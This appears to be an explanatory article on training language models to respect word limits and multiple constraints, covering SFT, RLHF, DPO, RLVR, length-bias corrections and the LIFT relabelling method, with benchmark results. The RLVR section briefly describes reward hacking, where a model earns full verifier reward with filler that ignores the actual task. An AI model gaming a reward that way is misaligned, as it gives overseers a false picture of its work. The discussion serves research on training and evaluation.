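# How language models are trained to follow length limits and multiple constraints, and how reliably they do so

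## What constraints are, how models are trained to follow them and how compliance is scored

A large language model is a program that writes text in response to a prompt. Users often want that text to be short, follow a particular layout or avoid certain words. Researchers call such a requirement a constraint when the user includes it in the request. In the prompt "Summarise this article for ten-year-olds in at most 100 words, in three bullet points, without the word 'however'", the task is to summarise the article, and the four constraints are the age of the readers, the word limit, the bullet points and the banned word.

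Limits on word count, the number of bullet points or the use of "however" are verifiable constraints, because a short program, called a verifier, can check them. A requirement that a text suit ten-year-olds is a soft constraint, because checking it takes judgement. The grader is then usually a person or an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the first one's answers. *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) splits every instruction into a task description and a set of constraints, and counts the instruction as followed only if the answer meets every constraint.

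The line between verifiable and soft constraints is a little blurred in practice. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) give the example of an email that has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts the sentence in bold, the asterisks cause an exact text match to fail, although most readers would probably say the model complied.

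Developers say they want models to respect such requirements. The April text of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of intended model behaviour, says that when the best answer does not fit a requested format, the assistant should typically give the best answer that does. OpenAI has revised the document several times since, including in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it describes the Spec as a target, not a claim about present behaviour. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a comparable document, *Claude's constitution*, which concedes that Claude may not always live up to it.

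### Tokens, words and the decision to stop

Word limits are awkward for language models because the models write in tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, a rare word or a surname may take several, and punctuation marks often take tokens of their own. As a rule of thumb, 100 tokens make about 75 words in English, but the ratio varies with the subject and varies a great deal between languages. A limit of 100 words therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed number of tokens. The model also has no built-in word counter, so it has to infer how far along it is from the text it has written so far.

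At every step, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, including one that marks the end of the answer. The answer ends when the sampling procedure picks that token. To obey the limit in the example, the model has to make the end token likely after the third bullet is complete and before word 101. This takes planning as well as counting. If the first bullet uses 60 words, only 40 remain for the other two, and the model can't delete words it has already written. A model that writes out its reasoning first can draft, count and cut before giving its answer.

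Developers can also set a hard cap on the number of tokens a model generates. OpenAI's help page about response length lists token caps alongside verbosity settings, clear instructions, examples and stop sequences (strings of text at which generation halts). A cap guarantees a maximum length only in tokens, and it doesn't make the model finish within that limit, so an answer that reaches the cap breaks off mid-sentence. For this reason, OpenAI committed in its April 2025 Model Spec to tell the model whenever a developer sets a cap other than the default. If the user then asks for a rewritten file that will not fit, the model should deliver a first part and offer to continue. OpenAI counts refusing, abridging the file and running out of tokens halfway as violations.

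### What four kinds of training teach about a 100-word limit

A model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. It then learns to follow instructions, usually in several stages that differ in how much information they give it about a word limit.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the last of them the end marker, training minimises

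$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the token $y_t$ after the prompt and the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$. Suppose the example summary is 84 words long. Training then makes each of its tokens more likely, including the end marker after word 84. The number 100 plays no special part in the loss. An 84-word text would serve equally well as an example for "at most 90 words" or "about 85 words", and the model can learn what "at most 100" means only from regularities across many prompts with different limits. SFT also includes no bad answers to learn from. If the writer of an example overshot and produced 120 words, the model learns the overshoot as readily as anything else.

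This suggests that the breadth of the examples should matter a good deal for SFT, and there is some evidence that it does. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared training on a full dataset with training on subsets chosen by various selection methods. Selection improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but the full dataset gave better results on verifiable constraints. The comparison covers many kinds of constraints, so it does not show whether breadth matters for length in particular.

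Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the example with a comparison. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, so that its scores agree with the raters' choices. The standard formula for the pairwise preference, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

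Here $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred, $y_l$ is the other answer, $r_\phi(x, y)$ is the score that the reward model with parameters $\phi$ gives to answer $y$, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_w$. The function $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being preferred. Developers fit $\phi$ to make the raters' observed choices as probable as possible. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for becoming too different from the model they started with.

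The reward model gives the language model one score for the whole summary. The word limit affects that score only to the extent that raters considered it and the reward model learned this from their choices. Few raters count the words when comparing two summaries. If the limit is 100 words and a rater chooses a 130-word summary over a 96-word one because it reads better, the reward model learns to favour the answer that broke the limit. Length bias, the tendency of raters and reward models to prefer longer answers, makes this more likely.

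Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the same kind of comparison but does without the separate reward model. It trains the language model on the pairs directly, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

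Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset. The model in training gives the whole answer $y$ a probability of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and a frozen copy from before training gives it $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss ties the model to that copy. The two logarithms measure how much more likely each answer has become since training began. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

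With DPO, what the model learns depends on how the two answers in a pair differ. If a 96-word summary is preferred to a 130-word summary of equal quality, the difference is length, and the training signal is fairly clear. Even then, the model may learn to write shorter answers instead of staying under the number in the prompt. A verifier can help to build the pairs. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, sampled answers from five models and paired one that met every constraint in the prompt with one that broke at least one. However, such a pair doesn't show which constraint the rejected answer broke. It may have run to 130 words, or it may have been 90 words long but included a forbidden word such as "however".

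Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the most direct of the four methods. The model writes an answer, the verifier counts the words, and the reward is 1 if the count is at most 100 and 0 if it is higher. No rater's impression comes into it. A common algorithm for turning these rewards into training updates is GRPO, from work by Shao and colleagues in 2024. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, collects their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and computes for each answer $i$ an advantage

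$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. Say the model writes four summaries of 88, 97, 112 and 140 words. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Pyatkin and colleagues used 16 answers per prompt in place of these four, but the arithmetic is the same.

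Even this signal is coarse. The 112-word summary gets no more reward than the 140-word one, and training penalizes every token in it equally, including those in its two good opening bullets. If all the answers in a group fail, they all get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Training is harder when a prompt contains several constraints, because a weak model will rarely earn a reward that requires meeting all of them. Zhang and colleagues point out that rewarding the share of constraints met makes different failures look alike. In the running example, leaving the soft constraint aside, a 95-word summary that contains "however" and a 130-word summary that avoids it would both earn two thirds. Their method keeps some of the failed answers and deletes the constraints they broke from the prompt. The 130-word summary fails under the original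 prompt but succeeds under a copy with no word limit. Since the two prompts differ only in the word limit, comparing the results isolates that constraint, which an averaged reward cannot do.

A verifier also rewards only what it checks. Three bullets of filler without the word "however" would earn full marks for the verifiable constraints in the example, even if they didn't summarise the article. Gaps like this commonly allow reward hacking, where a model gets a high reward without doing what its designers wanted.

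### How researchers score compliance

IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues at Google and Yale released in November 2023, became the model for later tests. They wanted to avoid human graders, who are slow and expensive, and LLM judges, which make mistakes, so they used only constraints that a program can verify. The test has 25 types of constraint in nine groups. Four types concern length (the number of words, sentences or paragraphs, and the number of paragraphs combined with a required first word for one of them), while others cover keywords, letter frequencies, JSON output, capital letters, a fixed closing phrase or a ban on commas.

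The test has 541 prompts. The team wrote each one by attaching one to three randomly chosen constraints to a basic request. Random combinations can be illogical, such as a request for five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words, so the team used a language model to find and remove these prompts. They had a model rephrase the rest to avoid testing only one wording, then checked and edited each prompt by hand.

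IFEval scores every answer with a strict and a loose check. The strict check runs the verifier on the original answer. The loose check also runs it on copies from which a program has removed the bold and italic marks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. An answer passes the loose check if any of the eight versions, including the original, passes. The loose check is meant to avoid failing answers because of an opening such as "Sure, here it is:" or in cases like the email in bold.

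As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, the loose check can pass responses that break a word limit. Suppose a prompt asks for three bullets in at most 100 words, and the response has three bullets, one per line, with 45 words in each. The full response is too long at 135 words, but the loose check also tests it with the last line removed, and that version passes at 90 words. The bullet count passes too, because the check tests each constraint separately and the unaltered version has three bullets. The strict score is therefore more reliable for length limits.

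Each check yields two percentages. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the answer meets every constraint, and constraint-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints met across all prompts. Zhou and colleagues call the second measure "instruction-level" accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues use that term for the first. When every prompt has the same number of constraints, prompt-level accuracy cannot exceed constraint-level accuracy. It also drops quickly as constraints are added. A model that meets each constraint 90% of the time, independently, will meet all the constraints in a three-constraint prompt only 73% of the time.

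The first results, which Zhou and colleagues reported for GPT-4 and for the small version of Google's PaLM 2, were as follows.

| Accuracy on IFEval, 2023 | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 S |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level, strict | 76.89% | 43.07% |
| Prompt-level, loose | 79.30% | 46.95% |
| Constraint-level, strict | 83.57% | 55.76% |
| Constraint-level, loose | 85.37% | 59.11% |

GPT-4 broke at least one constraint in nearly a quarter of the prompts on the strictest reading, and met about 85% of the constraints on the most lenient reading of the same answers. Some researchers report the average of the four figures, which *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* treats as the standard protocol. GPT-4's average would be 81.3%, which doesn't correspond to any single definition of success. An "IFEval score" with no further label is therefore hard to compare with another. A separate problem is that even small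 models now score above 80% on the test.

All of these measures depend on what counts as a word. The simplest rule is to split the text at every space. Another is to count unbroken runs of letters and digits, which drops all punctuation. A person would most likely count eight words in the sentence "The state-of-the-art model didn't pass – it scored 3.5". Splitting at spaces gives nine, because the dash counts as a word. The second rule gives 13, because it breaks up the hyphenated phrase, the contraction and the decimal number.

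Differences of this size matter when an answer is close to its word limit, as it tends to be when a model uses its full allowance. Suppose the summary for ten-year-olds has 98 words, none of them hyphenated or contracted, and each bullet begins with an asterisk and a space. A verifier that splits at spaces counts the three asterisks as words, gets 101 and fails the answer, while one that ignores punctuation counts 98 and passes it. If the first verifier supplies the reward in RLVR, the model learns to leave room in its word count for the asterisks.

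## InstructGPT and the preference for longer answers

InstructGPT is a family of models that OpenAI trained with human feedback to follow instructions better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team started from GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for SFT and then ranked four to nine model answers to each prompt. The team used the rankings for RLHF, with proximal policy optimization (PPO) as the reinforcement learning algorithm.

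The contractors found explicit constraints, not counting safety constraints, in 26% of the prompts used to train the reward model. When they evaluated the models, they also marked whether each answer satisfied the constraint in the instruction, for instance "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less." Pooled over three model sizes, InstructGPT satisfied the constraint more often than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues show the rates only in a bar chart, so the exact size of the gain is hard to determine.

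InstructGPT probably met constraints more often than GPT-3 partly because it was more likely to attempt the task at all. A model that ignores the task will usually miss the constraints too. One sample prompt contained a news article and asked for two bullet points about the job market, each with a hyphen, a capital letter and a final period. GPT-3 responded with more paragraphs of employment statistics. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT was also less likely to fail at the instruction as a whole.

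The reward model learned only from the rankings, so the constraint labels had no direct part in training. When using the largest model themselves, the team noticed that it still did worse with several constraints at once, as in "list 10 movies made in the 1930's set in France", and when asked for a summary in a set number of sentences. They give no figures for either weakness.

OpenAI's researchers also noticed that InstructGPT hedged too much. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain matters, and they suspected that the contractors tended to prefer hedged answers and that the reward model learned this preference. A reward model can learn a preference for longer answers in much the same way. OpenAI tried to discourage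 long answers in its instructions for the final evaluations, which asked for answers that were not "overly long or rambling".

### How much of the reward gain comes from length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three public preference datasets. In WebGPT, human raters compared answers to general questions. Stack has technical questions from StackExchange, with upvotes serving as preferences. RLCD has conversations in which a language model wrote both answers in each pair, one from a prompt designed to make it worse.

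Answers became longer on all three datasets, and their rewards rose. To find out how much of the rise was due to length, the team sorted answers from before and after PPO into buckets 20 tokens wide. They compared the average rewards before and after PPO within each bucket, then averaged the differences, giving more weight to buckets with more answers. For example, if answers of 100 to 120 tokens score the same before and after training, that bucket shows no gain, even if the model now writes 200-token answers that score higher.

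| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, SFT model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate against SFT: PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against SFT: PPO with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate against SFT: longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

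The 2% estimate for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before and after training fell into the same length buckets. A second run, with a stronger penalty for moving away from the SFT model, gave more overlap and put the share at 15%, which still leaves 85% of the gain to length. The Stack figure is higher partly because the SFT answers were already close to the 256-token maximum and had little room to grow.

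Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at the length of the answer:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in answer $y$, and $L$ is a target length the team fixed for each dataset. On WebGPT, $L$ was 156, so an answer of 156 tokens earned 1 and an answer of 78 tokens earned 0.5, regardless of content. As the table shows, this reward did about as well as the real reward model.

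The win rates come from simulated annotators, which are LLM judges built on OpenAI models and may also favour long answers. But such a preference can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave longer text than the length-only reward on WebGPT and RLCD but won less often. The team hypothesises that the penalty for moving away from the SFT model discourages repetition and other padding, so the model lengthens its answers by adding description instead. When they removed that penalty, the win rates for the length-only reward fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

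So some of the extra length may well be useful to a reader who set no limit, but even useful extra length is a problem for a reader who asked for 100 words.

### How a mild preference becomes a strong one

The preference data itself favors longer answers only slightly. The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. Some of this preference is reasonable, since a longer answer can contain more information.

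The reward models favored longer answers much more strongly than their training data did. Across sets of eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. This is probably because quality is hard to learn from such data and length is easy. The WebGPT reward model agreed with the raters on 61.5% of test pairs, only about six points better than always choosing the longer answer. On most training pairs it gave the two answers nearly equal scores. When it confidently favored one answer, it usually chose the longer one, whether or not the raters had preferred it.

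The direction of the bias depends on what the preferences are about. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgments of harmlessness, and its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with answer length, perhaps because a short refusal is often the harmless answer. Training a language model to score well on it didn't make the answers longer.

A small example shows what happens next. Suppose a reward model scores answers as

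$$r(x, y) = q(x, y) + 0.01\,|y|$$

where $q$ is the quality of the answer and $|y|$ is now its length in words. The prompt asks for a summary in at most 100 words. One summary has 96 words and a quality of 3.0, and another has 160 words and a quality of 2.5. Their rewards are 3.96 and 4.10, so the longer summary wins, although it is worse and breaks the limit.

A gap of 0.14 gives the longer summary only a 53% chance of being preferred under the Bradley–Terry formula. Reinforcement learning amplifies this small advantage because it accumulates over many updates. Adding a word increases the total reward as long as it lowers quality by less than 0.01. Summaries stop getting longer when another word would lower quality by more than that, or when the penalty for moving away from the SFT model cancels the gain.

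DPO also lengthened answers in Singhal and colleagues' runs, raising the average from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

These are small models by current standards, and reward models trained on better data may rely less on length. The team also tried reward models with 13 billion parameters, but accuracy improved only slightly, so size alone didn't seem to help much.

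### Correcting for length

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount $\alpha$ for each word. In the example, $\alpha = 0.01$ cancels the bias exactly, and the shorter summary wins by 3.0 to 2.5. With $\alpha = 0.002$, the longer one still wins, by 3.78 to about 3.77. With $\alpha = 0.02$, the penalty is too large by 0.01 per word, which can reward the model for leaving out useful material. In practice, nobody knows the right value in advance, and the bias may not be the same for every word.

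Singhal and colleagues tried a penalty of this kind, scaled to the usual spread of the rewards. On WebGPT and Stack, training with the penalty did not raise the reward. On RLCD, the penalty cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but simulated annotators preferred the resulting answers to those from ordinary PPO only 44% of the time. The team also tried leaving long samples out of training, rescaling the reward and strengthening the penalty for moving away from the SFT model. In every run that trained successfully, the answers were still longer than the SFT model's.

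*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested corrections on a newer training method, iterative DPO. In each round, the model writes two answers to every new prompt, a reward model picks the better one, and DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs. Over four rounds, the average answer grew from 1,409 to 1,709 characters. When the model being trained also judged the answers, the average reached 2,412 characters.

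A length penalty shortened answers only slightly, from 1,709 characters to 1,689. It also lowered the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 from 13.1% to 12.2%. Kim and colleagues conclude that the approach often fails. In the first round, they tried three penalty strengths, and the strongest produced slightly longer answers than no penalty (1,433 characters against 1,418). Differences this small could easily be noise, but they are no evidence that a stronger penalty would have worked.

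Length-regularized DPO, which Park and colleagues proposed in 2024, puts the correction into the training loss. It adds $\gamma\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)$ to the difference inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, where $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ are the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. This attributes part of each preference to length. If the preferred answer is longer, the loss starts lower and the pair influences the model less; if it is shorter, the pair influences the model more. For the summaries of 96 and 160 words, with $\gamma = 0.01$ per word, a preference for the shorter one has almost twice the influence of a preference for the longer one at the start of training (0.65 against 0.35, compared with 0.5 for both in ordinary DPO).

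In Kim and colleagues' experiment, this reduced the average length from 1,709 to 1,613 characters with almost no loss in the win rate, undoing about a third of the growth since the start of the four rounds. Their own method labels each prompt with preferences such as conciseness or depth and describes them to the model in an added instruction. It ended at an average of 1,187 characters, but it started from a model that already averaged 1,135, so the gap in final length overstates how much the later rounds contributed.

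Other corrections try to separate length from quality inside the reward model. Singhal and colleagues removed training pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. This worked well on Stack, where answers fell to 148 tokens, below the SFT model's 203, and beat ordinary PPO's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, it removed the correlation with length, but the reward model was only 52.6% accurate, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62.

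The same researchers got more consistent results, at least for the reward model, by adding pairs that rank a rejected answer to the right question above a good answer to a different question. The ranking in these pairs depends on relevance, so length is less useful as a shortcut. On WebGPT, the correlation between length and reward halved to 0.35, and the reward model's accuracy rose slightly, to 62.5%. Results for the models trained with this reward were less consistent, and on RLCD their answers became longer than with ordinary PPO. A more direct design gives the reward model two outputs, trains one to track length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and uses only the second as the reward.

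Developers can also leave the reward model unchanged and estimate its length bias afterwards. They score a large number of answers, fit a smooth curve to the average score at each length, and subtract the curve from every new score. Suppose answers of 96 words average 3.5 and answers of 160 words average 4.0. The two summaries, with rewards of 3.96 and 4.10, then get corrected scores of 0.46 and 0.10, so the shorter one ranks higher. Unlike a fixed penalty per word, the curve lets the correction for each extra word vary with length. But if the longer answers in the sample really were more informative, the curve includes some of that quality, and subtracting it removes the credit they deserve.

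### Why these corrections don't teach a stated limit

All of these corrections target the general link between length and reward. Most don't use the number in the prompt at all. Write the corrected reward as $r'(x, y) = r(x, y) - c(|y|)$, where $c$ is either a fixed charge per word or a fitted curve. Let $x_{100}$ and $x_{200}$ be two prompts that differ only in asking for at most 100 or at most 200 words. For any answer $y$,

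$$r'(x_{100}, y) - r'(x_{200}, y) = r(x_{100}, y) - r(x_{200}, y)$$

because the correction is the same in both cases and cancels. A 160-word summary breaks the first limit and meets the second. If the reward model gave it the same score under both prompts before the correction, it will do so afterwards. The extra term in length-regularized DPO has the same limitation, since it depends only on the lengths of the two answers.

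Separating quality from length doesn't solve this either. Suppose the 160-word summary is better, with a quality of 3.5 against 3.0. A reward model with no length bias would score it higher even when the user asked for at most 100 words, unless it had been trained on comparisons that treat the limit as part of quality.

Shorter answers will break fewer maximum limits, but only by accident. The cut from 1,709 to 1,613 characters is about 6%. Applied to a 130-word summary, it would leave about 123 words, still well over a 100-word limit. The same cut would make a model more likely to miss a request for at least 300 words.

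Singhal and colleagues' length-only reward is close to one that would train a model to follow stated lengths, but it uses the same target length, $L$, for the whole dataset. On WebGPT, a 160-token answer received a reward of 0.97 even if a short reply would have suited the question better. If $L$ were taken from each prompt instead, the same formula would reward the model for writing the length the user asked for.

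## Teaching maximum word limits by relabelling preference pairs (LIFT)

Length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT) trains models on preference pairs whose labels take into account a word limit in the prompt. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2025), Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta and New York University added word limits to the prompts of ordinary preference pairs and swapped the labels wherever the preferred answer broke the limit. They released a first version under the same title in 2024, and the 2025 conference paper adds several experiments.

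The method follows from Yuan and colleagues' view that the right length for an answer is undefined until somebody states it. A request such as "Give me information about Coco Gauff" could call for a few sentences about the tennis player or for several pages, depending on things the prompt leaves out, such as whether the user will hear the answer or read it on a laptop. A judge comparing a 60-word answer with a 600-word one has to guess which length is right, and a reward model trained on the judge's choices learns those guesses. Length penalties don't help with this, because they assume that each prompt has a best length. Yuan and colleagues therefore think evaluations should state the length and models should be trained to follow it.

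### A test in which overlong answers lose

To measure how well models follow length limits, the team added limits to two existing benchmarks. AlpacaEval has 805 general instructions, and an LLM judge based on GPT-4 compares each answer with a baseline answer. The team removed three instructions that already stated a length, leaving 802 for the new version, AlpacaEval-LI. The second benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 harder questions in areas such as coding and writing. The team gave each question three limits, producing the 240 prompts of MT-Bench-LI. Every prompt in the new benchmarks begins "Answer the following instruction using N words or less", where N varies.

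The limit N is the length of the shortest of the answers that GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large gave to the original prompt. That answer also serves as the baseline. A model that exceeds the limit loses the comparison automatically. If it stays within the limit, the judge compares the two answers without seeing the limit.

The table shows results for some leading models of early 2024. The first column gives the share of answers that exceeded the same limits when the prompt didn't mention them.

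| Model | Over the limit, limit not stated | Over the limit, AlpacaEval-LI | Over the limit, MT-Bench-LI | Win rate, AlpacaEval-LI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 77.1% | 49.3% | 44.2% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o | 77.8% | 39.0% | 39.2% | 35.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 57.8% | 37.0% | 37.9% | 32.9% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 84.8% | 28.2% | 38.3% | 11.3% |
| Mistral Large | 49.7% | 17.6% | 20.8% | 28.8% |
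| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 84.2% | 10.2% | 20.3% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 88.6% | 7.0% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

All of these models were instruction-trained, yet their violation rates on AlpacaEval-LI differed by a factor of seven. General ability doesn't explain the differences. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the smallest Llama model in the table, broke the fewest limits, while GPT-4 Turbo broke almost half. GPT-4 Turbo wrote better answers when it did comply. Its 29.2% win rate comes entirely from the 50.7% of its answers that were within the limit, so it won about 58% of those comparisons, compared with about 24% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

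A violation rate counts an answer one word over the limit the same as one 50% over, and GPT-4 Turbo produced both kinds. Whether a near miss counts as a violation also depends on the team's word counter, which used NLTK, a Python text-processing library, and removed punctuation. For the earlier example sentence, "The state-of-the-art model didn't pass – it scored 3.5", it gives ten words instead of eight, because it splits "didn't" in two and doesn't recognise the dash as punctuation.

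Yuan and colleagues argue that this design removes the benefit of padding, since a longer answer eventually breaks the limit. That is true of padding past the limit, but a judge that likes long answers can still reward a model for using the whole allowance. The baseline is exactly as long as the limit permits, so an answer that complies can be no longer than the baseline. A model that stops at half the allowance probably starts at a disadvantage, even if half was enough to answer well.

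### How the relabelling works

The team started with 3,200 preference pairs from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked the answers. They set aside 223 pairs whose answers differed in length by fewer than ten words. From each of the remaining 2,977, they made two new pairs, one with a loose word limit and one with a tight one.

Suppose the preferred answer has 180 words and the rejected one has 120. The loose limit is the length of the longer answer plus ten, or 190 words. Both answers comply, so the original preference stands. For the tight limit, the procedure draws a random number between 120 and 180, say 150. The 180-word answer breaks this limit, so the 120-word answer becomes the preferred one. If the human ranker had preferred the 120-word answer, it would be preferred under both limits.

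| Human ranker preferred | Winner at "190 words or less" | Winner at "150 words or less" |
|---|---|---|
| The 180-word answer | 180 words | 120 words (reversed) |
| The 120-word answer | 120 words | 120 words |

The first row gives the model a reason to use the number. Call the 180-word answer $A$ and the 120-word answer $B$, and let $h(x)$ be the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss for prompt $x$ when $A$ is preferred. It is positive if training has made $A$ more likely relative to $B$. The two new pairs together contribute

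$$-\log \sigma\big(h(x_{190})\big) - \log \sigma\big(-h(x_{150})\big)$$

to the loss. If the model ignores the limit, $h$ is the same for both prompts, and the sum can never fall below $2 \log 2 \approx 1.39$, its value at the start of training. The only way to lower it is to favour $A$ under the loose limit and $B$ under the tight one. With $h(x_{190}) = 2$ and $h(x_{150}) = -2$, for instance, the sum is about 0.25. The length corrections for reward models cancelled out when two prompts differed only in the limit. Here the difference between the prompts is what the model has to learn.

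Pairs in the second row have no such contrast, because a model can fit them by always favouring the shorter answer. The number of pairs in each row therefore matters, but the published counts are inconsistent. Yuan and colleagues report that the preferred answer was shorter in 1,083 of the original pairs and longer in 1,894. Their procedure reverses a pair when the preferred answer is longer, so it should produce 1,894 reversed pairs, but both versions of the paper report 1,083.

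The total of 5,954 new pairs doesn't show which figure is wrong, because it is twice 2,977 either way. Other work on the same dataset suggests that the error is in the number of reversals. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, found that the preferred answer was longer in 59.8% of their OpenAssistant evaluation pairs. That is close to the 59.2% given by the count of 1,894 out of 3,200. If the team followed the procedure as they describe it, about 32% of the new pairs were reversals, and the 18% figure is probably a mistake in the text.

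With 1,894 reversals, the shorter answer is preferred in 68% of the new pairs. A model could therefore do fairly well by learning to favour shorter answers whenever a limit is mentioned, regardless of the number, and the experiments have to rule this out.

### What the training changed

The team used DPO to train four Llama models on the original and relabelled pairs together, and to train comparison models on the original pairs alone. For Llama-2-70B, they also tested length-regularized DPO. The results on AlpacaEval-LI were as follows.

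| Starting model | Further training | Violation rate | Win rate | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B base | DPO | 65.8% | 4.6% | 216 |
| | Length-regularized DPO | 45.0% | 7.7% | 178 |
| | LIFT | 7.1% | 13.6% | 151 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | None | 28.2% | 11.3% | 162 |
| | DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% | 135 |
| | LIFT | 2.7% | 14.2% | 140 |
| Llama-3-8B base | DPO | 58.1% | 5.0% | 202 |
| | LIFT | 6.1% | 11.1% | 153 |
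| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None | 7.0% | 22.5% | 145 |
| | DPO | 7.1% | 25.1% | 143 |
| | LIFT | 3.1% | 25.6% | 161 |

The higher win rates for the two base models come almost entirely from far more answers meeting the word limit. When Llama-2-70B met the limit, it won about 13.5% of comparisons after ordinary DPO and about 14.6% after LIFT, so the quality of its compliant answers was similar.

Results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct provide some evidence that LIFT teaches more than brevity. Compared with ordinary DPO, LIFT cut the model's word-limit violations by more than half, even though its average answer grew from 143 to 161 words. In an example from the team, the LIFT-trained model was asked for help with handwriting in at most 20, 40 and 80 words. It wrote 12, 31 and 70 words, respectively, and 456 when given no limit.

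Length-regularized DPO shortened answers in general, as its designers intended. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* after finding that DPO made a small model's answers about twice as long as those in its preference data. Their penalty brought the lengths back close to the SFT model's. But when prompts stated a length limit, 45.0% of answers still exceeded it with the stronger of the two penalties that Yuan and colleagues report, and 63.8% did with the weaker.

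Yuan and colleagues write that for this comparison they had to reverse the sign of the length term in the published formula, although that formula already discourages length. They may have worked from a different version. The penalty evidently discouraged length as intended, since the answers got shorter.

In the clearest test of whether a model uses the stated number, the team multiplied every limit in AlpacaEval-LI by factors from 0.9 down to 0.1. At the lowest setting, "200 words or less" became "20 words or less", and nearly all the limits were under 50 words, a range with few training examples. The violation rate of Llama-2-70B with ordinary DPO climbed to almost 100% as the limits shrank, and the rate with length-regularized DPO rose similarly. With LIFT, the rate stayed below 10% throughout, and below 20% on MT-Bench-LI, results that a general preference for 150-word answers could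 not produce.

The same held for GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, where each limit was a fraction of the reference solution's length. The LIFT-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct never exceeded a limit. But the team doesn't report how many answers were correct, and a limit of one tenth of the reference solution's length leaves room for little beyond the final number.

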